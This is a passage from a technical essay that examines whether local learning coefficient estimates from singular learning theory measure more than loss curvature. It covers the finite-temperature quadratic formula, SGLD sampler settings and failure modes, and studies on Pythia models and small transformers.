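as long as the flattest eigenvalues stay far below $1/s$. With $\alpha = 2$, each tenfold increase in $s$ raises the estimate 3.2 times. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same polynomial growth for the effective dimension of a model at a given scale.

The formula holds only for $\alpha > 1$. Each direction far below the threshold contributes about $\tfrac12 s\mu$, and for $\alpha > 1$ these contributions add up to a fixed multiple of the number of steep directions. For $\alpha \le 1$, each tenfold range of ranks adds at least as much as the previous one, so the total depends on where the spectrum ends. When $\alpha$ is well below 1, the estimate approaches $\tfrac12 s$ times the trace, so it grows in proportion to $s$ and reflects the total curvature instead of the number of steep directions.

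This matters because the exponent that Meterez and colleagues measured for the Gauss-Newton matrix was 0.96. Suppose the threshold $1/s$ equals the eigenvalue at rank one million. The directions up to rank ten million, where the measurement ends, contribute about 1.2 million to the estimate. The other 158 million could add anything from nothing, if their eigenvalues are zero, to 7.8 million, if their eigenvalues all equal the one at rank ten million, so the estimate could be anywhere from 1.2 to 9.0 million. If the power law continued to the last rank, the estimate would be 2.8 million, with over half coming from directions that nobody has resolved. A tenfold increase in $s$ would then multiply the estimate by 5.7. With the Hessian's exponent of 0.65, the unresolved directions would contribute about three-quarters of the estimate, and the Hessian's negative eigenvalues are a further complication.

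Ji and colleagues measured this growth in Pythia-1B. They estimated the Fisher spectrum of each of its 144 attention heads and MLPs on strings of nested brackets, using 32 Lanczos steps from each of four random vectors. They measured each weight in units of the typical weight in its matrix. For the final checkpoint, the table shows how much the quadratic estimate grew with each tenfold increase in $s$:

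| $s$ reaches | Growth in the estimate |
|---|---|
| $10^3$ | 6.7 times |
| $10^4$ | 4.8 times |
| $10^5$ | 3.9 times |
| $10^6$ | 4.0 times |
| $10^7$ | 6.7 times |
| $10^8$ | 8.4 times |

A plateau would give a factor near 1. Between $10^4$ and $10^6$, the estimate grew roughly as $s^{0.6}$, which corresponds to a power-law exponent of about 1.7. That is much steeper than the 0.96 measured for the whole 168-million-parameter model, but the 0.96 came from ordinary web text, and bracket strings probably exercise fewer directions.

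The last two rows are less reliable. At $s = 100$, the median estimate was 13% below the value it would have if every direction were far below the threshold, so the largest eigenvalue must be at least 0.0015. By the $\lambda_1/m^2$ rule for Lanczos depth $m$, 32 steps can then resolve eigenvalues down to about $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ at best, and the threshold falls below this near $s = 700{,}000$. Beyond that, the growth depends on where Lanczos places the large group of eigenvalues near zero. The four random vectors agreed to within about 1.4% at $s = 10^6$, but their agreement doesn't show that 32 steps are enough. The evidence against a plateau is therefore good at moderate $s$ but weak at the largest values.

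### Low estimates and full rank

An LLC estimate can be low even when the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues. Suppose the eigenvalues in a million directions follow a power law with $\alpha = 2$. None is zero, so the LLC is 500,000, but the estimate at $s = 10^6/\mu_1$ is 785.

Muta and Imaizumi propose using twice the estimated LLC to decide which eigenvalues to treat as zero, because twice the true LLC is never less than the rank. Twice an estimate at finite temperature may be less. Their tests on small GELU networks used $n = 1{,}024$ and a prior radius of 1, which gives $s \approx 148$. On a quadratic loss, any direction with a curvature below about 0.007 would then contribute less than half its full amount to the estimate. Their results are consistent with this, since twice the estimate roughly bounded the number of large eigenvalues, while many smaller ones decreased gradually.

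Estimates made at different temperatures are not comparable either. With the standard choice $\tau = n/\log n$, increasing $n$ from 10,000 to a million examples raises $\tau$ 67-fold. If the estimate grows as $s^{0.6}$, it becomes about 12 times larger for the same weights. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) describes the inverse temperature as controlling the resolution at which an estimate captures the geometry of the loss. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that a higher $\tau$ makes the estimate more local and less biased, but noisier, and gives a bias proportional to $1/\log\tau$. That rule describes how the estimate approaches its limit, so it cannot correct an estimate that is still rising as a power of $s$.

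The quadratic formula's estimate also depends on the scale of the weights. The two rescaled versions of $f = ab$ compared earlier, with largest eigenvalues of 2 and 100, both have an LLC of 1/2. At $s = 0.1$, the formula gives 0.08 for the first and 0.45 for the second. Lau and colleagues proved that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of parameters. An estimate with a fixed prior radius has this property only once $s$ is large enough to resolve every curved direction.

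### When the checkpoint is not a minimum

The analysis above assumes a local minimum, the only kind of point where the LLC is defined. A point with a negative Hessian eigenvalue is not a local minimum, and Granziol and Juarev measured very large negative eigenvalues in a 120-billion-parameter model. In the quadratic formula, a direction with $\mu = -0.001$ contributes −0.5 at $s = 500$, which cancels the contribution of one steep direction, and −4.5 at $s = 900$. From $s = 1{,}000$ on, the formula has no finite value, because the loss falls at least as fast as the prior's penalty rises. Only higher-order terms of the loss can then keep the draws nearby.

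A leftover gradient has a similar effect. Ji and colleagues work out the case of a single direction with $K = \tfrac12(u-b)^2$, where the sampler starts at $u = 0$ but the minimum is at $b$. With $\tau = 100$ and $\rho = 1$, the estimate should be 0.5. It falls to about zero for $b = 0.1$ and to −1.5 for $b = 0.2$, because the sampler draws points with lower loss than the starting point. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the estimate must be positive at a local minimum of the training loss. A negative estimate is therefore a clear warning that the point is not a minimum, but a positive one does not show that it is, since many steep directions can outweigh a few negative ones.

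Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge the problem but still apply the estimator throughout training. They obtained stable estimates when they kept the draws close enough to the checkpoint, which on a quadratic loss means a small $\rho$ and hence a small $s$. To keep the draws from diverging along a direction of curvature $-c$, $s$ must be below $1/c$. Every positive direction flatter than $c$ then contributes less than 1/4, so the estimate leaves out much of the flat part of the spectrum that the LLC should describe.

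Another remedy is to use a loss that has an exact minimum at the checkpoint, so that its Hessian has no negative eigenvalues there. The KL divergence that Ji and colleagues use has this property. So does the "behavioral loss" proposed by Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which is the average squared difference between a network's outputs and those of the original network. Its LLC is a different quantity, equal to or higher than the LLC for the training loss, because a parameter change can alter a network's predictions without changing the average training loss, but the behavioral loss stays at zero only if the predictions stay the same.

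### Is the finite-temperature value the one that matters?

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the limit $\epsilon \to 0$ is the wrong target for real networks. Training stops after a finite time, so the weights implement an algorithm plus some noise, and the useful question is how many parameter settings compute nearly the same function. They therefore keep the loss scale and define

$$\lambda(\epsilon) = \frac{d \log V}{d \log \epsilon}.$$

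Their example is the loss $c^2w^2 + w^4$ with a small $c$. The quadratic term dominates only when $w$ is below $c$, where the loss is below about $c^4$, or $10^{-8}$ for $c = 0.01$. Above this loss, the direction behaves as quartic and $\lambda(\epsilon)$ is 1/4. The LLC in the strict sense is 1/2, but at this $c$ the difference would affect the posterior only after something like a hundred million examples.

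The free energy of a quadratic loss supports their case. With a Gaussian prior of radius $\rho$ and $n$ examples, the integral gives

$$F_n = nL_n(w^*) + \tfrac12 \sum_i \log(1 + n\rho^2\mu_i).$$

The sum is the penalty for complexity, and its derivative with respect to $\log n$ is exactly the finite-temperature formula with $s = n\rho^2$. The formula therefore gives the rate at which the penalty grows with $\log n$ at the current amount of data. This rate settles at $\lambda$ only once $n$ is large enough to resolve the flattest curved direction. In the earlier example of a million directions with $\alpha = 2$, setting $\rho^2\mu_1 = 1$ gives a penalty of about 1,570 at a million examples, whereas $\lambda \log n$ would be 6.9 million. The penalty grows roughly as the square root of $n$ until $10^{12}$ examples, and the logarithmic law would begin to hold only beyond that.

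A similar restriction applies to Muta and Imaizumi's generalization bound. They prove that near a global minimum, a lower LLC gives a tighter bound on how far the loss on new data can exceed the training loss. Their proof requires the excess loss to be below a quarter of the smallest positive eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is $10^{-9}$, the excess loss must be below $2.5 \times 10^{-10}$, and no trained language model is likely to be that close to a minimum.

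The finite-temperature value also has drawbacks. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the choice of $\epsilon$ an open problem and suggest fitting it to the question, for example by using the variation in loss between training runs with different random seeds. Fixing the prior radius makes the value depend on parameter scaling, as ordinary measures of flatness do and the LLC does not. And on a quadratic loss, the spectrum and the choice of $s$ determine the finite-temperature value. An estimate can reveal more than curvature only if the draws reach parameters where the loss departs from its quadratic approximation.

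## Do learning-coefficient estimates in language models show more than curvature?

A local learning coefficient estimate shows more than curvature only if the sampler reaches parameters far enough from the checkpoint that the loss departs from its quadratic approximation. But if the sampler moves the weights too far, the estimate describes networks that no longer behave like the trained one.

### How SGLD draws its samples

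The estimator of Lau and colleagues uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). A chain starts at the checkpoint, and each step updates the displacement $u$ by

$$u_{k+1} = u_k - \frac{\eta}{2}\left[\tau \nabla L_B(u_k) + \frac{u_k}{\rho^2}\right] + \sqrt{\eta}\,\xi_k ,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $L_B$ is the loss on a random batch and $\xi_k$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The first term in the brackets lowers the loss, the second pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint, and the noise pushes them away. The estimate is again $\tau$ times the average excess loss, here taken along the chain.

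SGLD never rejects a step, so its draws follow the intended distribution only if the steps are small and the chain is long. Along a direction with curvature $\mu$, the chain becomes unstable if $\eta\tau\mu$ is above about 4. Flat directions need about $2\rho^2/\eta$ steps to spread out. If $\mu_1$ is the largest curvature and $s = \tau\rho^2$ as before, the chain therefore needs at least about $s\mu_1/2$ steps. With 200 steps, it can resolve curvature down to about $\mu_1/400$. A Lanczos run reaches the same limit in 20 steps. Preconditioning, which takes smaller steps along coordinates with large gradients, can improve on SGLD's limit.

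Hoogland and colleagues describe three ways the method fails. The estimate explodes if the gradient term is too large, it does not converge if the step size is too small, and the chain moves to parameters with lower loss if the pull towards the checkpoint is too weak. They chose their settings by grid search. They also reused the same random noise at every checkpoint, which makes the curve of estimates over training smoother.

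*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) applied a preconditioned version of the learning-coefficient estimator to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. One estimate for the largest model took 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU.

| Model | $\tau$ | $\rho$ | $s$ | Chains and steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-million-parameter language model, Hoogland and colleagues | 21.7 | 0.07 or 0.1 (the paper gives both) | 0.11 or 0.22 | 20 chains of 200 |
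| 50,000-parameter regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues | 67 | 0.12 | 1 | 10 chains of 5,000 |
| Pythia, 14 million to 6.9 billion, Urdshals and colleagues | 30 | 0.058 | 0.1 | 4 chains of 100 or 200 |

These values of $\tau$ are far below the theoretically recommended value of $n/\log n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Hoogland and colleagues explain that a larger $n$ requires smaller steps, and therefore longer chains and larger batches. For the language model, they replaced $n$ with the batch size of 100.

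The choice of $\tau$ limits how large an estimate can be, because the average excess loss equals the estimate divided by $\tau$. Suppose a model has an LLC of 5 million, the lower bound that the measured Fisher spectrum gave for the 168-million-parameter model. With $\tau = n/\log n$, which is about 137 million for that model's 3 billion training tokens, the excess loss would be 0.04. At $\tau = 30$, it would have to be about 170,000. Uniform guessing among Pythia's 50,304 tokens gives a loss of 10.8, so an estimate at $\tau = 30$ cannot be much above 325 unless the sampled models do worse than uniform guessing. Such estimates may rank checkpoints correctly, but they are probably thousands of times smaller than the LLC.

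### Developmental stages in small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues used the estimates to divide training into stages. They trained a two-layer language model without MLPs on part of the Pile and placed a boundary wherever the smoothed LLC curve levelled off. This gave five stages, which they compared with separate measurements of what the model had learned.

In the first 900 steps, the model learned which token tends to follow which. By step 6,500 it was using the positions of tokens and predicting common longer sequences. Between steps 6,500 and 8,500, some heads learned to attend to the previous token. By step 17,000, other heads had become induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. The team found no significant change in the last stage. The first four stages appeared with all five random seeds, although their exact boundaries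 depend on how one smooths the curve and how flat it must be to count as a plateau.

The learning-coefficient estimate fell during the third stage, while the model was still learning. A measure that only tracked training progress would not have fallen, so the estimate responds to something else in the network, which could still be curvature.

Hoogland and colleagues compared learning-coefficient estimates with Hessian statistics only for the regression transformer, which learns to fit a linear function to examples in its input. The trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian revealed only one of the four boundaries between stages of its training. From about step 20,000, the learning-coefficient estimate kept rising while these statistics fell. The researchers point out that the directions of highest curvature dominate the Hessian statistics.

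The comparison does not rule out curvature as the source of the estimates, because the trace and the estimate depend on the same eigenvalues in different ways. For example, a spectrum with one eigenvalue of 1,000 and a thousand of 0.1 has a trace of 1,100, and the quadratic formula gives an estimate of 46 at $s = 1$, the scale used for the regression transformer. If the large eigenvalue falls to 500 and the small ones rise to 0.2, the trace falls to 700 but the estimate rises to 84. A fair test would compare the sampled estimate with the quadratic formula, using the whole spectrum and the same $s$.

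Curvature could also explain the large fall in the learning-coefficient estimate late in the regression transformer's training. Many weights in the final normalization layer went to zero, and Hoogland and colleagues suspect this made the output insensitive to many other parameters. If so, the Fisher matrix would also have fewer large eigenvalues.

### Compressibility in Pythia models

A model with a lower LLC has more parameter settings with nearly the same loss, so it should need less precise weights. Urdshals and colleagues turn this into a rough formula for the number of bits per weight needed to keep the increase in loss below $\epsilon$:

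$$b \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters. To test the connection, they rounded the weights to evenly spaced values and recorded the smallest number of intervals that kept the loss within 0.5 of its original value. They did this for checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000.

The number of intervals rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC over much of training, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98 after the team excluded checkpoints that did not follow the line. Other kinds of compression gave weaker results. When the team removed small singular values from the weight matrices, models with higher LLC estimates were mostly harder to compress, but the relation flattened late in training for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Removing attention heads gave curves too uneven to compare.

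The high $R^2$ is weaker evidence than it seems, because the LLC estimate and compressibility both mostly rise during training. Except in the three smallest models, the LLC estimate rises smoothly with the training step, and Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting compressibility against the step gives similar curves. Any other quantity that rises smoothly during training might fit about as well.

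The formula does not explain the linear fits. Its $\lambda$ is at most $d/2$, so at a tolerance of 0.5 its main term is at most half a bit per weight. Most of the required precision must come from terms the formula leaves out. The formula also makes the number of bits linear in $\lambda$, so the number of intervals should grow exponentially with $\lambda$. Over a narrow range, though, an exponential can look like a straight line.

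Curvature alone would also link the two measurements. Rounding to a grid with spacing $\Delta$ gives each weight an error with variance $\Delta^2/12$, which raises a quadratic loss by about

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{24}\operatorname{tr} H .$$

A model with a larger trace therefore needs a finer grid. At $s = 0.1$, the quadratic formula is close to $0.05 \operatorname{tr} H$, unless much of the curvature lies in directions with Hessian eigenvalues above about 10. When this approximation holds, the LLC estimate and the number of intervals would both rise with the trace, even if the loss were exactly quadratic.

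Adding Gaussian noise of the same scale to every weight should be the most direct check, because at small $s$ an estimate is close to $\tau$ times the increase in loss under such noise. But Urdshals and colleagues found a more complicated relation for this noise than for noise proportional to each weight. They suspect this is because the weights change in size during training. Preconditioning may contribute too, since in a short chain it moves some weights much further than others.

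### Measuring the part beyond curvature

Ji and colleagues measured the quadratic and higher-order parts of the estimate separately. They used Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and an MLP. They moved the weights of one of these 144 components at a time. The task was to close nested brackets of four types. Where a closing bracket came next, the final model's top prediction was correct 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also legal. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

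Their loss was the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions. They also defined a region in which the model's behaviour hardly changes. Within it, the KL divergence is at most 0.02, the ordinary loss changes by at most 0.1, accuracy changes by at most two percentage points, and no weight matrix or bias vector moves by more than half its typical size.

The table shows how much the loss differed from its quadratic approximation as the team moved the weights in random directions. It covers 33 components at all 154 released checkpoints, and $\rho$ is in units of the typical weight.

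| $\rho$ | Cases in which all draws stayed in the region | Median departure from the quadratic approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | nearly 100% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 88.5% | 0.65% |
| 0.2 | 52% | 2.5% |
| 0.4 | 18% | 9.8% |

The first row is expected, because any smooth loss is nearly quadratic close enough to a minimum. The third row is more informative, because the quadratic approximation was off by only 2.5% even when a typical weight moved by 20%. At that distance, some draws left the region in about half of the cases.

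These draws come from the prior, whereas at large $s$ the loss keeps samples from moving far along steep directions. The team therefore also drew from the distribution that a quadratic loss would give, and used these draws to estimate the correction for higher-order terms. At $s = 10^4$, the median correction was 0.03% of the estimate, and the correction was below 0.33% in 90% of cases. Most of it came from quartic terms. Inside the region, then, an LLC estimate is almost entirely a count of directions steeper than the chosen threshold, and it keeps growing with $s$ because the spectrum has no gap.

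This does not show that the true LLC is half the number of curved directions. A direction along which the loss rises only as $bu^4$ contributes close to its full 1/4 once $\tau\rho^4 b$ is well above 1. In the run at $s = 10^4$, $\tau\rho^4$ was about 1.6. At the final checkpoint, the average quartic coefficient of a whole component was between about 0.01 and 1.3, so a single direction's share was probably far too small to detect. Purely quartic directions, if any exist, would be detectable only at much higher $\tau$.

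Higher-order terms matter more further out. The team sampled seven components with a method that rejects unsuitable steps so that it targets the exact distribution. At $\rho = 0.4$ and $\tau = 1{,}000$, one MLP's estimate at step 2,000 was 44% above its quadratic value, but by then the draws had left the region. The estimates for the four attention heads were 2% to 11% above their quadratic values. The method failed its convergence checks at very high $\tau$, where steep directions force steps so small that flat directions take too long to explore.

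### Does local curvature show which components matter?

To test whether curvature could still be a useful guide to what a network computes, Ji and colleagues first used interventions alone to identify 26 components that carry out the bracket task. For example, erasing the directions that represent the currently open brackets cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while erasing random directions hardly changed it. They then measured the effect of each of the 144 components by setting its output to zero and recording the KL divergence from the original predictions.

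At the final checkpoint, the components' LLC estimates had a rank correlation of 0.64 with these effects overall, 0.51 among attention heads and 0.80 among MLPs. The estimates used $s = 10$, where they are nearly proportional to the Fisher trace. Their rank correlation with the trace was 0.997, so sampling provided almost no information beyond the trace.

For brackets in natural text, the correlation with the effects fell from 0.64 to 0.16, and among attention heads it was slightly negative. This test is weaker because it had only 177 scored positions, compared with 5,493 for the synthetic strings, and the team had not identified the relevant components on natural text. The correlations also depend on the units used for weight changes. When every weight moved by the same absolute amount instead of in proportion to the typical weight size in its matrix, the correlations were 0.86 on synthetic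 strings and 0.56 on natural text. Since weights can be rescaled without changing the model's predictions, neither choice of units is obviously correct.

The team also tested whether the Fisher trace and the causal effect of a component change at the same time during training. After adjusting for loss, weight size and training step, the median partial rank correlation between their changes from one checkpoint to the next was 0.51. The correlation was positive for 97% of components, and an independent set of strings gave similar results for the 33 components tested. But most of this correlation reflects a trend across the whole model, because replacing each component's own effect with the median effect of all components gave almost the same value, 0.50.

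A component's curvature depends on its inputs and on how later layers use its output, so it can change even if the component's own weights do not. The team combined weights from different checkpoints to attribute changes in the trace to each source. Later layers accounted for 44%, earlier layers for 35% and the component's own weights for 21%. A rise in curvature is therefore weak evidence that the component itself has learned something.

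Changes in the count of steep directions at $s = 10^6$ were more specific to the component, with a correlation of 0.40 with its own effect and only 0.13 with the median effect. For the 26 components that carry out the task, however, the correlation with their own effect was 0.09. Ji and colleagues suggest that these components grow more important by strengthening directions already counted as steep, which raises the trace but not the count.

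Estimates for single components can also miss redundancy. For example, the output $a + b - ab$ at $a = b = 1$ stays at 1 if either parameter is set to zero, but falls to 0 if both are. With squared error, the loss near this point is $u^2v^2$, where $u$ and $v$ are the changes in $a$ and $b$. Each parameter alone has an LLC of 0, but the pair has an LLC of 1/2. The Hessian is zero, so an exact LLC would show this joint dependence while no measure of curvature could.

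Pythia-1B's eight first-layer heads behave similarly. At step 32,000, removing all of them lowered the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, while the effects of removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08. At the final checkpoint, the joint LLC estimate was 5.8% below the sum of the eight separate estimates. Overlapping curvature predicts that gap, so the gap does not reveal the kind of redundancy in the example.

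There is some evidence that higher-order terms contain useful information about interactions between components. Ji and colleagues measured how changing one component alters the model's response to another, a quantity that the Fisher matrix does not contain. Over training, this quantity correlated only weakly with the non-additive effects of removing both components. The median partial correlation was about 0.15 for pairs of components in the bracket task and 0.05 for control pairs.

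### What happens when the sampler leaves the region?

At their usual settings, SGLD chains do not stay in the region where the model's predictions are preserved. Ji and colleagues tested all of Pythia-1B and five of its components at four checkpoints, using the reference software's settings of $\tau = 636$ and $\rho = 0.1$. After 160 steps, a typical weight had moved by about three times its original size, and none of the 48 chains ended inside the region. Keeping the movement within 5% of a typical weight's size would require a $\rho$ of about 0.0012. With $\tau$ at its usual value, the pull towards the checkpoint would then be so much stronger than the loss gradient that the chain would sample only the prior.

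Most of the resulting estimates were negative because the gradient steps fine-tuned the model on the bracket strings. At the final checkpoint, the whole model's loss fell from 1.38 to 0.81. This failure may not carry over to studies that sample on the Pile, because the models have already trained on that text and further training on it should lower their loss less. A more general concern is how far the chains can move from the trained weights. The $\rho$ of 0.058 that Urdshals and colleagues used is about 2.4 times the typical weight in Pythia-1B, although their preconditioned chains may have been too short to spread that far.

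Ji and colleagues also ran SGLD on every component throughout training, with a much lower $\tau$ of 1.77 and almost no pull towards the checkpoint. When they sampled the whole final model this way, its loss rose to 10.6, about as bad as uniform guessing. If the sampled loss is roughly the same at every checkpoint, the estimate is little more than the negative of the checkpoint's own loss, shifted and rescaled. Over all 154 checkpoints, the estimate's correlation with the negative loss was 0.99. After step 2,000, however, a constant sampled loss explained less than half of the variation in the estimate.

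Over training, the learning-coefficient estimates for single components tracked how accurately a linear probe could read the distance to the last unmatched bracket from the model's internal state, with a partial correlation of 0.46. No local measure, such as curvature, did this. The correlation was only 0.02 between neighbouring checkpoints, so the association may only reflect two quantities that both changed slowly over training. Part of the association came from the size of the weights, since the same noise disturbs small weights more than large ones.

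These wide-ranging estimates also tracked the quartic coefficient, with a partial correlation of 0.50, but not the Fisher trace. SGLD estimates can therefore reflect more than curvature, but in this experiment they did so by measuring how badly the model fails under large amounts of noise. Those measurements may be informative about training, but they were made far from the small neighbourhood in which singular learning theory defines the LLC. The experiment covers one model and one synthetic task, and results may differ with other settings or preconditioning.

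### Tests with known answers

Some of the evidence that the samplers are accurate comes from networks whose LLC is known exactly. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) compared five samplers on deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in a row without nonlinear functions. Mathematicians have derived exact LLCs for these networks, so researchers can generate parameters with different known LLCs and check the estimates against them. SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which Urdshals and colleagues used, performed best. The test networks had up to about 100 million parameters.

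Theory does not guarantee this success. Existing proofs that SGLD converges assume limits on how fast the gradient can grow, and linear networks with two or more layers break these limits. The same problem arises with the loss $u^4$. Without the noise and the pull towards the checkpoint, a step multiplies $u$ by $1 - 2\eta\tau u^2$, so once $u^2$ exceeds $1/(\eta\tau)$, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore argue for judging samplers by how well they describe the neighbourhood of a solution, and they regard explaining the samplers' good local performance as an open theoretical problem.

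In some linear networks, curvature is enough to give the correct LLC. If all the matrices are square and invertible with width $w$, changing the weights can alter the network's overall function in $w^2$ independent ways, and the LLC is $w^2/2$, half the rank of the Hessian. A network with four layers of width 100 therefore has 40,000 parameters and an LLC of 5,000. Higher-order terms can matter when some matrices lose rank, as in one of Muta and Imaizumi's examples, so accurate estimates at those points are stronger evidence that the samplers measure more than curvature.

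Linear networks may also be easier to measure than language models. In the invertible case, 30,000 of the 40,000 eigenvalues are exactly zero. If the other 10,000 are well above zero, the estimate levels off at the correct value of 5,000 once $s$ is large enough. Ji and colleagues found no such gap in the eigenvalues of Pythia-1B, and the estimate was still rising at the largest $s$ they tried. A sampler that passes the linear test could therefore work as intended on a language model and still return a value that depends mainly on the choice of $s$.
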